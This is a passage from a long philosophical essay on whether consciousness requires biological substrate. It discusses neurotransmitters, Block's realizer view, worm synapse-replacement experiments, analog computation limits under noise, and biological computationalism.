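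The philosopher William Bechtel recounts this history in *Reductionistic Explanations of Cognitive Information Processing* (2022) and argues that many theorists still treat synapses as electrical switches. Biologists know of more than twenty small-molecule transmitters and over a hundred peptide transmitters in mammalian brains. This variety would be hard to explain if transmitters only switched currents on and off. Bechtel suggests that it lets receiving cells respond in many ways, such as by changing their metabolism or switching on genes.

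The same transmitter can also excite one cell and inhibit another, depending on the receptors and the state of the receiving cell. Noradrenaline made the zebrafish swim harder by acting on β receptors and give up by acting on α1 receptors. So the molecule does not itself carry alertness around the brain.

If dopamine and noradrenaline exchanged places throughout someone's brain, and every receptor, transporter and enzyme changed to match, each cell would still respond to each signal as it did before. If only the molecules changed places, the brain's signalling would be severely disrupted. The receptor claim explains both outcomes, and it gives no reason to expect experience to change in the first case.

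Psychedelic drugs resemble some of the brain's own transmitters and can transform perception. A commenter on the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* takes this as a sign that transmitters themselves may play a key role in consciousness. The blogger replies that these drugs change how likely other neurons are to fire, and that anything affecting experience probably has to work through such changes. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer the realizer or intrinsic claim to the receptor claim.

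### How chemicals change the brain's computations

Thagard (2002), in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, argues that the brain's many transmitters affect the style and speed of its computing, partly by changing what happens inside each cell. A typical cell contains about a billion protein molecules, and a signal at a receptor can set off many reactions among them at once, so a neuron can do much more with its inputs than add up currents.

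Chemicals also affect which cells influence one another. Neurons that use the same transmitter form pathways, which Thagard compares to a coarse wiring diagram, while hormones reach distant cells through the blood without any wiring. Signals also take longer to cross a chemical synapse (about half a millisecond) than an electrical one (a few microseconds).

Most synapses are chemical, even though electrical synapses are faster. Thagard cites two advantages of chemical synapses: they can amplify a signal, and they allow a neuron to combine excitatory and inhibitory signals from many other neurons.

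These are all differences in what cells do, so they support the receptor claim. Thagard regards the chemistry as computation in the strict mathematical sense. He cites Marcelo Magnasco's 1997 proof that chemical reactions can carry out the operations of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. The proof doesn't show that a computer can do everything chemicals can. But if the brain's chemicals matter because of the computations they perform, functionalists can reasonably ask whether something else could perform them. Thagard grants that the brain might have evolved with purely electrical pathways.

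Thagard hoped that molecular models would help explain the origins of emotional consciousness, which a functionalist could hope for too. He later argued against substrate independence in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022), but he based that argument on the energy that any real information processing needs.

Daniel Dennett, a functionalist, thought that a mind is conscious because of what it can do. But in *Kinds of Minds* (1996), he gives a practical reason why it can matter what a mind is made of. An animal has to dodge a stone before it hits, so its brain needs materials that carry signals fast enough. He saw no reason to think that speed itself creates a mind. Martians who thought a million times faster than we do might find us as stupid as trees, but they would be wrong to conclude that we had no minds.

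Loginov, Vasilyev and colleagues (2026), in *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room*, describe a slow mind that is harder to believe in. The inhabitants of a crowded planet reproduce, neuron by neuron, a few seconds of David Hume's brain activity as he drinks claret and thinks about induction. Each inhabitant acts at most once a day, so the process takes several years. Loginov and colleagues find it highly implausible that the taste of wine would arise anywhere on this planet, though they accept that a functionalist can simply say that it would.

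Even if minds need a minimum speed, this wouldn't favour the brain's chemistry over electronics, because electronic circuits can switch much faster than chemical synapses. Dennett's other practical reason is more relevant to neuromodulators. Nervous systems evolved in bodies that already used molecules as keys for particular locks, and neurons are covered in such locks, so a replacement part would have to respond to the right keys and supply them to its neighbours. This is much like the problem of replacing a neuron among living neighbours, and it could make a duplicate very hard to build without making experience depend on anything except function.

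### Whether transmitters are vehicles of computation

*The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters*, an abstract for the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's 2026 conference, treats the chemistry as a bigger problem for computational theories. A vehicle of computation is whatever a computation operates on, such as the digits in a calculator. Philosophers often assume that the brain's vehicles are spikes, and that only their rate and timing matter. A silicon circuit could produce pulses with the same rate and timing, so computations on spikes would be medium independent.

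The abstract points out that nobody has shown that transmitters aren't vehicles too, and proposes to give evidence that some of them are, at least in part. If so, it argues, one of three things follows:

- Some of the brain's cognitive operations are not computations.
- The brain doesn't literally carry out the kind of computation that existing mathematical theories describe.
- Some of the brain's computations depend on a particular medium, as digestion does.

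However, a transmitter could be a vehicle even if none of these things were true. A spike consists of sodium and potassium ions crossing a membrane, yet a computation that uses only the spike's timing is medium independent. Similarly, a computation might use only the amount of dopamine at each place and time, in which case a suitable voltage could replace the dopamine. To show that the computation depends on its medium, one would have to show that its rules are defined in terms of dopamine itself, as digestion is defined in terms of food and its chemical breakdown.

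If the evidence did show this for some of the brain's computations, those computations could take place only in systems with the right molecules, which would be a problem for premise 3. It would threaten premise 4 only if experience depended on those computations or on the molecules themselves.

### People and mice without a modulator

If experience required one particular modulator, a person who had never had it should have no experience. People with dopamine β-hydroxylase deficiency, a rare genetic condition, provide a test for noradrenaline. They make none because they lack the enzyme that turns dopamine into it. Their blood pressure drops sharply when they stand up. The drug droxidopa helps because a different enzyme can convert it into noradrenaline.

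Jepma and colleagues (2011), in *Neurocognitive function in dopamine-β-hydroxylase deficiency*, gave five of these patients and ten matched healthy people a broad set of cognitive tests. Everyone took the tests twice, the patients once on medication and once off it. The patients had smaller brains on average, and their pupils widened unusually little or not at all during the tasks. But their cognitive performance was close to normal. The one clear exception was a task that required attending to things in quick succession, which they had trouble with when off medication.

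With only five patients, the study could easily have missed moderate impairments, and it wasn't designed to measure experience. But the patients can talk about their lives and nobody doubts that they are conscious, so human experience doesn't require noradrenaline.

The patients' experience might still differ from other people's in ways the tests didn't detect. Their brains had also had a lifetime to adjust, and Jepma and colleagues suggest that other neuromodulators may have taken over noradrenaline's work. That would fit the receptor claim well, because it would mean another molecule can do some of the same jobs. The astrocyte pathway that Lefton and colleagues traced in mice also starts with noradrenaline. If people have it too, either something else triggers it in these patients or they manage without it.

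Alenina and colleagues (2009), in *Growth retardation and altered autonomic control in mice lacking brain serotonin*, also bred mice without brain serotonin by deleting the gene for the enzyme that starts its production in the brain. The mice grew slowly, and about half died in their first four weeks. Others survived into adulthood, although they slept more in the daytime and had trouble controlling their breathing and body temperature. The females were fertile and produced milk, but they looked after their pups so badly that few survived.

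Serotonin strongly affects a mouse's body and behaviour, but adult mice without it still wake, sleep, mate and give birth. So if ordinary mice are conscious, these mice very probably are too.

Both cases are evidence that experience does not require one particular molecule. They do not show that experience could survive without chemical signalling, because the patients and the mice still had glutamate, acetylcholine and dozens of other transmitters.

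### The intrinsic claim

Losing a molecule also means losing its effects, so to test the intrinsic claim directly, we would have to replace a molecule with another that had exactly the same effects. A hypothetical "twin-dopamine", for example, would bind to all of dopamine's receptors equally well, and the same transporters and enzymes would clear it at the same rates. If the intrinsic claim is true, replacing someone's dopamine with twin-dopamine might alter or remove some of their experience.

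If replacing a molecule with a different one that had the same effects on neurons changed a person's experience, the person could never tell us, because their neurons would fire as before. Chalmers imagined a switch between neurons and silicon, and found it too strange to believe that a person's experience could change without their noticing.

Chemists probably couldn't make twin-dopamine, since a molecule with a different structure would almost certainly bind a little differently somewhere. Isotopes of one element come much closer to having the same chemical effects, so experiments with isotopes of the anaesthetic xenon bear on this question.

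The intrinsic claim might appeal to panpsychists, who think that all matter has some very simple kind of experience. But they would still have to explain how the experiences of many molecules combine into a person's, an objection Ned Block raises in a January 2026 interview on Sean Carroll's *Mindscape* podcast. Even if every molecule has some experience, it doesn't follow that a brain needs dopamine rather than other molecules with the same effects.

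### Block's roles and realizers

Block is sympathetic to the realizer claim. In *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness* (2001), he writes that functionalists identify consciousness with a role, while physicalists identify it with whatever implements that role. He returns to the distinction in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026).

A role is a pattern of causes and effects, and a realizer is the physical mechanism that fills it. For example, being fragile is the role of breaking easily when struck. Glass is fragile because of its disordered molecular structure, while cast iron is fragile because of tiny cracks. Block thinks that two systems that carry out the same computation might differ in experience because their realizers differ.

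His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We know for certain only that beings like us are conscious, so we have to judge other systems by how much they resemble us.
2. They can resemble us in the computations they carry out or in the mechanisms that carry out those computations.
3. Two systems can share the computations without sharing the mechanisms.
4. We don't yet know which kind of resemblance matters to experience.
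5. So we can't assume that anything carrying out the right computations is conscious.

If resemblance in computations matters, a sophisticated AI system may have a better claim to consciousness than a simple animal, but an insect may have the better claim if resemblance in mechanisms matters. Block told Carroll that if he had to assign probabilities, he would give each possibility 50%.

He calls the mechanisms "subcomputational" because they lie beneath the steps of the computation. For example, adding two numbers is a computational step, and a mechanical calculator may carry it out by turning a gear. He admits that someone could describe the gear's turning as a computation too, but he thinks some lower level must involve something that isn't computation, unless the physical world itself consists of information.

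He suggests that the mechanism in brains is the repeated conversion of electrical signals into chemical ones and back. Pelczar quotes a 2022 tweet in which Block noted that all the systems we are sure are sentient process information mainly in this way, and said we would be "foolish to suppose that fact is unimportant." The fact is worth investigating, but every system we are sure about also has a metabolism, contains water and evolved on Earth, so a feature's presence in all of them doesn't show that it matters to experience.

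Block's other evidence comes from comb jellies, sea animals that may belong to the oldest surviving branch of the animal family tree. In at least one stage of their lives, their nervous system is purely electrical except where it connects to sense organs and muscles. Block regards comb jellies as an evolutionary dead end, whereas animals with electrochemical nervous systems gave rise to insects, octopuses and people. He speculates that electrochemical signalling may be what led to consciousness.

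The history of comb jellies only weakly supports this. Biologists still disagree about whether comb jellies or sponges branched off first, as Block acknowledges. A commenter on the podcast's web page objects that an animal which has survived for so long is hardly a dead end. More importantly, chemical synapses may have made animals better at learning and at combining signals, as Thagard's account suggests. Complex animals would then have evolved from ancestors with chemical synapses even if experience depended only on computation. Block also considers the possibility that chemical signalling helped with learning and with inhibiting other neurons, but he notes that some electrical synapses can inhibit too.

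### Mechanisms without a special material

Although Block writes about "meat", he told Carroll that he doesn't believe in substrate dependence. He contrasts himself with Seth, who he thinks emphasises the material itself. Neurons use ions such as potassium and calcium, but Block says different ions, or perhaps even something made of silicon, might provide a similar mechanism. An abacus and an electronic calculator add in different ways, and that difference might matter to him, but whether the abacus is made of iron or wood would not.

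So Block rejects computational functionalism while accepting that consciousness might occur in another material. His claim would count against consciousness in a program on an ordinary computer, but perhaps not in an artificial brain where charged particles and released chemicals alternately carried the signal, and those chemicals would not need to include dopamine or noradrenaline.

Block's view threatens premise 4 only at some grains of description. If we describe a brain by its computations and leave out the mechanisms that implement them, then according to the realizer claim, two systems could fit that description and differ in experience. If the description also requires each signal to change from electrical to chemical and back, the two systems no longer both fit it. A functionalist might then say that Block has only asked for a finer-grained description.

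Block could reply that this makes functionalism trivial. Chalmers wanted a functional description detailed enough to determine how a system would behave. If a purely electrical brain behaved exactly like ours, and its parts affected one another in the same pattern, Chalmers's principle implies that it would have the same experiences as ours. Block thinks it might have no experiences at all. Adding detail to the description until the two brains differ doesn't resolve this disagreement.

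### The missing mechanism

Block can't yet explain why turning electrical signals into chemical ones should produce experience, and he accepts that if biology is crucial, we need a breakthrough to explain why. According to the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?*, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's response to Block's paper amounts to asking what the mechanism is. The blogger agrees with Lau, and asks how a scientist could test whether a mechanism was necessary for experience itself rather than for behaviour.

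Nobody has explained why any computation should produce experience either, so the lack of a mechanism is no reason to prefer functionalism. But it does leave the realizer claim vague. Block mentions the changing mixture of ions in the fluid between neurons as one candidate, but he also says that other ions could play the same role. If the particular ions don't matter, he needs to say which feature of the mixture does, and why a system without ions couldn't have it.

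The blogger also argues that every realiser has a role of its own. A transmitter helps realise a neuron's role, but it also has the role of crossing a gap and binding to a receptor. Smaller structures realise that role and have roles too. On this view, Block and his opponents are arguing about which layer of roles matters. This is plausible, and it fits Block's willingness to accept other ions. But it doesn't show that the layer a computer program describes is the one that matters.

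Loginov and colleagues offer a thought experiment that poses more of a challenge to the realizer claim. A native Chinese speaker's transmitters stop working, and a tiny "Searle demon" runs between the neurons, passing on electrical impulses exactly as the transmitters would have. They think functionalists and biological naturalists would probably agree that the person still understands Chinese. By "understanding" they mean a conscious grasp of meaning, because that is what Searle's Chinese room was about.

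If biological naturalists agree, they should doubt that experience needs chemical signals. But Block doesn't have to agree, because the demon removes the alternation between electrical and chemical signals that he thinks might matter. We may also find it easy to imagine that the person still understands Chinese because the rest of them, including their living body and way of talking, stays the same. The example assumes that the demon preserves all the causes and effects. To do that in a real brain, it would have to reach astrocytes and blood vessels as well as the next neuron.

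### Schwitzgebel's two challenges

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel divides biological naturalists by what they think a computer would lack. Some think it could never match certain broad abilities of conscious animals, such as behaving flexibly or keeping long-term memories. Others think a computer could match all of these and still have no experience, because it would lack some finer process. He reads Block as exploring both ideas.

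To defend the first idea, Block would have to name an ability that consciousness requires and show that ordinary computers couldn't achieve it. Schwitzgebel suggests comparing computers with a frog, or whichever fairly simple animal one thinks is conscious. Computers still struggle to control a body in a complicated environment, but he sees no reason in principle why they couldn't catch up with a frog. Computers can also already learn, which is one of the benefits that Block considers for chemical synapses.

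The second idea is closer to the realizer claim, and Schwitzgebel's argument about intelligent aliens is one challenge to it. He argues that once we accept that conscious aliens could be made of various materials, anyone who excludes computer chips must explain why chips are too different.

Block can accept the variety, since he allows for different ions and perhaps even silicon. He could also suggest that most evolved aliens would have something like electrochemical signalling. On Earth, single cells released and detected chemicals long before there were nerves, and evolution built nervous systems out of cells that already did this. The same may happen elsewhere, but we have only one planet to judge from. Block would also still need to explain to Schwitzgebel why chips are too different. An advanced alien that signalled only with electricity or light would be a hard case for him. He could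 say that it might not be conscious, but that would be hard to believe of a creature that wrote poetry and mourned its dead.

Schwitzgebel's other challenge is that the realizer claim separates consciousness from psychological abilities such as learning and planning. Block already accepts a similar separation, between phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, deciding and reporting. He told Carroll that some simple animals might have experience with little access, and that machines might have access without experience. He could add that experience may have effects in us even if something else produces the same effects in a machine, just as legs help people move although cars have wheels.

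This answer is consistent, but it makes the realizer claim harder to test. If a machine without experience could have all the same abilities, we couldn't tell from its behaviour what it lacked. Schwitzgebel thinks the two challenges put the burden of proof on defenders of biological naturalism without refuting it, whereas Block thinks we have no reason to favour computations over mechanisms.

### New synapses in worms

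Biologists have replaced some chemical signals in a living animal, the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and usually has 302 neurons. Three experiments made increasingly drastic changes to the way one neuron signals to another.

Hawk and colleagues (2021) built a synapse called HySyn, which uses a peptide from *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish. They gave one cell the gene for the peptide and another the gene for its receptor. This created a new modulatory connection between cultured mammalian cells and, in living worms, rewired a circuit that controls behaviour. A foreign molecule can therefore work as a modulator if the receiving cell has a receptor for it, as we would expect from the receptor claim.

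Porta-de-la-Riva and colleagues (2023), in *Neural engineering with photons as synaptic transmitters*, used light instead of a transmitter. They gave the sending neuron an enzyme that glows when calcium rises inside the cell, and the receiving neuron a channel that opens in response to light. This restored avoidance behaviour in mutant worms that had trouble avoiding harmful stimuli because of a fault in glutamate signalling. In other worms, the team used the method to connect two normally unconnected neurons, and to turn an attraction to a smell into an aversion.

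In *Rewiring neural circuits by the insertion of ectopic electrical synapses in transgenic C. elegans*, Rabinowitch and colleagues (2014) used a vertebrate protein to add an electrical synapse between a smell neuron and a cell that it normally inhibits through a chemical synapse. The electrical synapse made the connection excitatory instead, and the worms stopped responding to an attractive odour.

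| Experiment | What carried the new signal | Effect on the worms |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk and colleagues | A peptide from *Hydra* | Rewired a behavioural circuit |
| Porta-de-la-Riva and colleagues | Light | Restored avoidance of harmful stimuli |
| Rabinowitch and colleagues | Electric current | Reversed a connection and removed a response to an odour |

The experiment with light is the most useful for functionalists because it restored the behaviour by replacing a missing chemical signal with something that isn't a molecule. Premise 3 is true only if replacements like this are possible for the whole brain. But a single link in an avoidance circuit is a simple case, and the new link did not have to reproduce everything glutamate does elsewhere in the worm. The enzyme that produces the light also needs a chemical fuel.

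We learn much less from the experiments about the realizer claim. We don't know whether these worms have any experience, and they can't report it. Even if they do, the rest of their nervous system still used chemical signals, so Block could say that the worms kept the mechanism required for experience.

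## Whether continuous concentration matters

A digital computer that simulates a brain has to round every concentration because it stores each one with a limited number of digits. In the worked example, rounding to the nearest hundredth left the activity stuck at 0.02 when it should have faded to zero. A critic may suspect that such errors matter more in a brain.

Some critics think continuous quantities let brains compute things that no digital computer can. Others think cells respond to differences in concentration too fine for rounded numbers to capture. If either group is right, premise 2 fails for any description that uses rounded values. A more radical claim is that experience needs continuity even if rounding would not change what the brain does. If that is true, premise 4 is false.

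### Continuous, analog and non-computable

A quantity is continuous if it can take any value in some range. "Analog" often means the same thing, but the philosopher Corey Maley uses it to describe a kind of representation. As Campero and colleagues explain his view, an analog representation gets larger or smaller as the thing it represents does. A digital representation expresses a number as digits, with a physical quantity standing for each digit. A problem is non-computable if no Turing machine could solve it, however long it ran.

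These properties can occur separately. If a host adds a coin to a pile for each guest who arrives, the pile is an analog record because it gets taller as the number of guests rises, but it grows in steps. The voltages in a digital chip vary continuously, but the chip uses them to represent 0s and 1s. No computer can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, although programs and yes-or-no answers are both discrete.

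If more dopamine stands for a bigger reward, dopamine is an analog representation in Maley's sense, whether or not its level is continuous. A machine that dropped more marbles into a tray for a bigger reward would also have an analog representation, though the number of marbles is discrete. That machine would satisfy a critic who thinks experience needs analog representation, but not one who thinks experience needs continuity.

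### Networks with infinitely precise weights

Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, proved that some continuous systems could, in theory, out-compute any digital computer. They studied networks with a fixed number of simple units, each of which holds a value between 0 and 1. At every step, each unit updates its value by the rule

*x<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = σ(Σ a<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub>(t) + Σ b<sub>ij</sub>u<sub>j</sub>(t) + c<sub>i</sub>)*

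where the *x*s are the units' values, the *u*s are inputs, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed weights. The function *σ* replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

If all the weights are fractions of whole numbers, the network can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. But one suitable irrational weight, whose digits go on forever without repeating, can let it compute things a Turing machine can't. If every possible program is numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, there is a decimal whose first digit is 1 if program 1 eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't, whose second digit does the same for program 2, and so on. No computer could calculate this number, but a network that had it as a weight could find out whether program 5,000 stops by repeatedly multiplying by ten until the 5,000th digit came to the front. Siegelmann and Sontag's proof similarly uses a network of about 1,000 units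 in which one weight encodes an infinite family of logic circuits, one for each length of input.

All the extra power comes from the information stored in the weight. A finite amount of information can describe a Turing machine or a network with fractional weights, but not a real number with infinite precision (Balcazar, 1997). Continuity isn't necessary for this extra power. According to *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), Cabessa and Siegelmann found that networks whose weights change over time have the same power even if each weight only switches between two values, because the pattern of switching supplies the unlimited information. A neuromodulator also changes the strength of connections over time, but it would add this kind of power only if its concentration rose and fell in a pattern that no computer could generate.

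A concentration can't have infinitely many digits, because it depends on a number of molecules. A mole of dopamine weighs about 153 grams, far more than any brain contains, yet the number of molecules in it has only 24 digits. Siegelmann and Sontag were thinking of other quantities that might have endless digits, such as electrical resistances and physical constants. But they grant that fractions could replace these constants without changing the qualitative behaviour over any finite time, which would include a brain's lifetime.

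### What noise does to the advantage

The network that looks up program 5,000 also multiplies any error by ten at each step. If its values are off by one part in a million, the error reaches the leading digit after about six steps, and every digit the network reads from then on is meaningless.

Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved a general result of this kind. They considered systems in which random noise disturbs the values at every step, and required only that the answers be right more often than chance by some fixed margin. Under almost any realistic kind of noise, such a system can recognise only patterns that a finite automaton (a machine with finitely many states, like the turnstile) can recognise, even with unlimited time and infinitely precise weights. Roughly speaking, noise makes neighbouring states hard to tell apart,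 so only a finite number of distinguishable states fit into a limited range. The proof covers networks of noisy spiking neurons and systems that mix analog and digital parts.

*Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021) reports that limited precision has the same effect as noise:

| Type of network | What it can compute |
|---|---|
| Whole-number weights | As much as a finite automaton |
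| Fractional weights | As much as a Turing machine |
| Infinitely precise weights | More than a Turing machine |
| Any weights, but values of limited precision | As much as a finite automaton |
| Any weights, with realistic noise | At most as much as a finite automaton |

Noise that follows a bell curve does even more damage. Maass and Sontag showed that it prevents a network from reliably detecting whether an arbitrarily long string of digits began with a 0, because it gradually erases the network's memory of the first digit.

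Siegelmann and Sontag said their networks could tolerate small enough errors. But the errors have to get smaller as the network reads more of the weight's digits, and noise in the brain doesn't shrink in this way.

This doesn't make brains inferior to computers, since a laptop has finite memory and is therefore also a finite automaton, though one with an enormous number of states. Maass and Orponen's proof also assumes that a system changes in discrete steps, whereas a brain changes continuously, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to brains. The reasoning behind it still applies, because brains are noisy. Vesicles fail to release and channels open at random, so anyone who thinks a brain uses infinite precision has to explain how it protects the later digits from this noise.

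Differential equations are another possible source of non-computable behaviour. Campero and colleagues cite a proof by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards that some of these equations have solutions no discrete system can compute. Neuroscientists describe much of the brain with differential equations, but nobody has shown that the brain relies on any with non-computable solutions. Chalmers also cites Pour-El and Richards, in support of his view that current physics gives no evidence of anything non-computable in the brain. Campero and colleagues leave open whether the brain does anything non-computable, and add that even if it does, consciousness might not depend on it.

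### How much detail neurons can use

Even without extra computing power, fine differences in a continuous quantity might affect what a brain does. Eliasmith (2000) argues in *Is the Brain Analog or Digital?* that there is a limit to how fine these differences can be. He concludes that the brain is digital (discrete) rather than analog (continuous) at the level of description that explains cognition.

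Eliasmith accepts that the underlying physics may be smooth, and claims only that a discrete description of the brain can be complete. In *Discreteness and Relevance*, a later reply to a critic, he compares neurons with transistors. A transistor's output rises along a smooth curve as its input increases, but engineers can treat it as either on or off because they design it so that ordinary noise won't switch it between the two.

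Spikes are roughly all-or-nothing, but the time between two spikes can take any value. If the exact time mattered, each spike could carry an infinite amount of information. Eliasmith divides time into small bins and asks how much a spike could convey by which bin it falls into. The maximum keeps rising as the bins shrink. For a neuron that fires ten times a second, it is between five and six bits per spike with bins of 5 milliseconds, and 14.7 bits with bins of 10 microseconds.

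Real neurons can't use such narrow bins. The axon alone shifts the timing of a spike by a few microseconds over 10 centimetres, and synapses are much less reliable than axons. Eliasmith cites measurements in which neurons coded most efficiently at a resolution of about 0.4 milliseconds, and puts the information in a spike at about three bits. He concludes that a description in steps of about a millisecond leaves out nothing that matters to cognition.

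This calculation assumes that all the information the brain processes passes through spikes before it affects cognition. Eliasmith considers hormones and similar influences, but says that they "merely moderate" what neurons do. That was easier to accept before research showed that an astrocyte's calcium and the adenosine around it, neither of which is a spike, can preserve a trace of the last few seconds. So we can't infer from a step of one millisecond how finely to describe a modulator.

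His more general argument still holds, because he also says noise would limit any other quantity the brain might use. We would have to work out the step size for each quantity from how noisy it is.

### Chalmers on analog quantities

The automata Chalmers describes in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* have components with finitely many values. He says his framework could include continuous values if cognition depends on them. A component could have a real number as its state, and differential equations could replace the step-by-step rules if time also has to be continuous. He considers it mostly a question of terminology whether to call the result computation.

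That reply defends functionalism but doesn't show that digital minds are possible, since a digital computer couldn't implement the continuous version exactly. Chalmers therefore adds that a discrete version would be good enough. He thinks it is implausible that a mental process depends on the tenth decimal place of some quantity, because background noise would swamp it. He gives the same answer to the worry about chaotic systems as to Godfrey-Smith's worry about late chips. The simulation only needs to do something the brain might have done if the noise had been slightly different.

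The neuroscientist Walter Freeman found that some chaotic systems settle into simple repeating patterns when a computer rounds their values. Eliasmith points out that Freeman was describing systems without noise, and that Freeman himself said adding noise reduces the problem. A simulation of a brain may therefore need random noise as well as enough digits.

Noise also means that the rules describing the brain have to give probabilities instead of a single next state. If a concentration is close to the boundary between two rounded values, chance may decide which value comes next. Chalmers says his definition extends to probabilistic rules with only simple changes.

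His argument here is about cognitive functioning. A rounded copy doesn't match a continuous brain exactly, so applying the argument to experience requires the looser form of premise 4, that similar organisation brings similar experience.

### Counting the molecules

So how finely can a cell respond to a concentration? A cube one micrometre on each side has a volume of 10<sup>−15</sup> litres. If the concentration of dopamine is 10 nanomolar, the average number of molecules in the cube is

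*10<sup>−8</sup> × 6.02 × 10<sup>23</sup> × 10<sup>−15</sup> ≈ 6*

If the molecules move in and out independently, the number at any moment typically differs from the average by about the square root of the average. Here that is about 2.5 molecules, or 41% of the average. At 100 nanomolar, the average is about 60 molecules and the number varies by about 8, or 13%. At 10 nanomolar, a cube a tenth of a micrometre across has no dopamine in it more than 99% of the time.

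At this scale, the equation for a modulator's level, *dm/dt = r(x) − km*, is only an approximation, because its smooth curve describes an average over many molecules. A whole number that changes at random would describe the molecules in the cube more accurately.

But a cell doesn't have to rely on a single moment. Its receptors keep catching and releasing molecules, and the relay inside the cell adds up their effects. Averaging *n* independent counts divides the random variation by the square root of *n*. Suppose, for illustration, that a fresh random set of molecules occupies the cube every 10 milliseconds. A cell could then get a better estimate by waiting, though not for too long, because the concentration itself is changing. The uptake rates given earlier suggest a limit of about 50 milliseconds in the striatum and two thirds of a second in the prefrontal cortex. If we count two concentrations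 as distinguishable when they differ by twice the random variation, we get these rough figures:

| Time spent averaging | Variation at 10 nM | Variation at 100 nM | Distinguishable steps from 10 to 100 nM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single count) | 41% | 13% | 5 |
| 50 milliseconds (5 counts) | 18% | 6% | 12 |
| Two thirds of a second (67 counts) | 5% | 2% | 43 |

Real cells could do better than this if their receptors are spread over a large surface, which lets them average over space as well as time. They could also do worse, because receptors bind at random and the enzymes inside the cell are noisy. Maass and Orponen note that averaging many noisy units brings the result close to the true value with high probability, but never eliminates the chance of a large error. The number of molecules therefore limits a cell's resolution but does not set it at a specific value.

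Six binary digits are enough to label 43 steps, and computers routinely use 32 or 64 for a number. Even if a cell could distinguish a thousand times as many levels, a computer could store them all. A long simulation would need extra digits to keep rounding errors from building up, but 32 or 64 digits leave ample room for them.

The number of molecules changes in whole steps, but each step can happen at any time, so counting molecules doesn't show that everything in a brain is discrete. However, the exact arrival times are mostly random, so they carry little precise information about the signal for a cell to use. Rounded concentrations therefore seem good enough to capture how the brain functions.

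### Continuity for its own sake

Some theorists think a close approximation would still leave out something experience needs. Fekete concludes that if machines can be conscious at all, they must be analog systems that change continuously in time and are open to their surroundings. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (Dror, Bergerbest and Salti, 2025) reports a similar view from the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano. He argues that consciousness unfolds in continuous time, whereas a digital computer works through simulated time in steps and can stop between them without affecting the result. He thinks such a machine could not have our sense of time flowing, though an artificial system with continuous dynamics might.

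The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru have developed the fullest version of this idea, which they call biological computationalism. They agree with functionalists that the brain computes, but think that it does so in a way that conventional computers don't. In their own summary of their 2025 paper, Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*, they give this kind of computation three features:

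- **It is hybrid.** Discrete events, such as spikes, affect continuous processes, such as voltages and chemical gradients, which in turn affect the next events.
- **It is scale-inseparable.** No clean line divides the algorithm from the hardware, because ion channels, cells, circuits and the whole brain all influence one another.
- **It is metabolically grounded.** Limited energy shapes how the brain is organised and what it can represent.

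Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* attributes the continuous part of the brain's computation to the fluid in the brain. This is right for a large volume of fluid, but molecules reach a single receptor one at a time.

*On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Milinkovic's talk about Milinkovic and Aru's paper, offers some evidence for each feature. Some neurons never spike and instead pass on a smoothly varying voltage. Experiments in the 1990s found that such signals can carry more information per second than spikes. These neurons are an exception to Eliasmith's picture of all-or-nothing cells. But they still carry a finite amount of information, so they don't give brains the infinite precision of Siegelmann and Sontag's networks. As an example of how limited energy affects neurons, the talk describes some that adjust their potassium channels rather than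 add more sodium channels, so that each spike uses less energy.

Milinkovic and his colleagues have also measured how closely small-scale activity in the brain depends on large-scale patterns. The link was stronger in people who were awake than in people under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon. Under ketamine, it was sometimes as strong as in waking, or stronger. It was weaker in deep sleep, but also in REM sleep, when people often have vivid dreams, so integration across scales may be a better guide to wakefulness than to experience. Since researchers calculate the link from digitised recordings, they can't use it to determine whether exact continuity matters.

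In their summary, Milinkovic and Aru reject a "biology or nothing" argument about consciousness and say that other materials might support the right kind of computation. The talk mentions neuromorphic hardware and machines that compute with fluids or fields. Their view therefore counts against consciousness in conventional digital computers but is compatible with substrate independence. They describe their three conditions as "at best necessary", so a machine could meet all three and still have no experience.

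### From how brains work to what experience needs

Dror and colleagues accept that the three features may describe the brain well, but they object that Milinkovic and Aru haven't shown why experience should consist partly in these features, which may just be how evolution happened to produce it. *Biological vs Artificial Consciousness* (2025), a blog post about the paper, makes a similar objection to the third feature. Brains have to save energy, but an artificial system might face different limits or none, and the blogger doesn't see why this difference would matter to consciousness. He accepts the first two features as an account of brains but still expects that a complete virtual brain would be conscious. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* grants that a simulated process differs physically from a biological one, but says this difference alone doesn't show that biology is necessary.

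The fact that brains work this way doesn't by itself show that experience requires it. Evidence from conscious animals isn't enough, because their brains have many other things in common too. Block's appeal to electrochemical signalling had the same problem. To show that continuity is necessary, we would want to compare a brain with a system that differs only in lacking continuity, and nobody has built one.

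A better theory would explain why experience needs continuity. Milinkovic and Aru suggest that a subject has to distinguish itself from its surroundings, and that continuous fields can help to draw this boundary across a whole organism. Their example is the electric fish, which gives off brief pulses and senses how the surrounding electric field changes. This explains how the field is useful to the fish, but a digital sensor that sampled the field often enough could presumably provide the same information. If continuity matters because of what it allows an animal to do, functionalists can reply that a digital approximation would be enough, and that it would need no more precision than noise makes useful.

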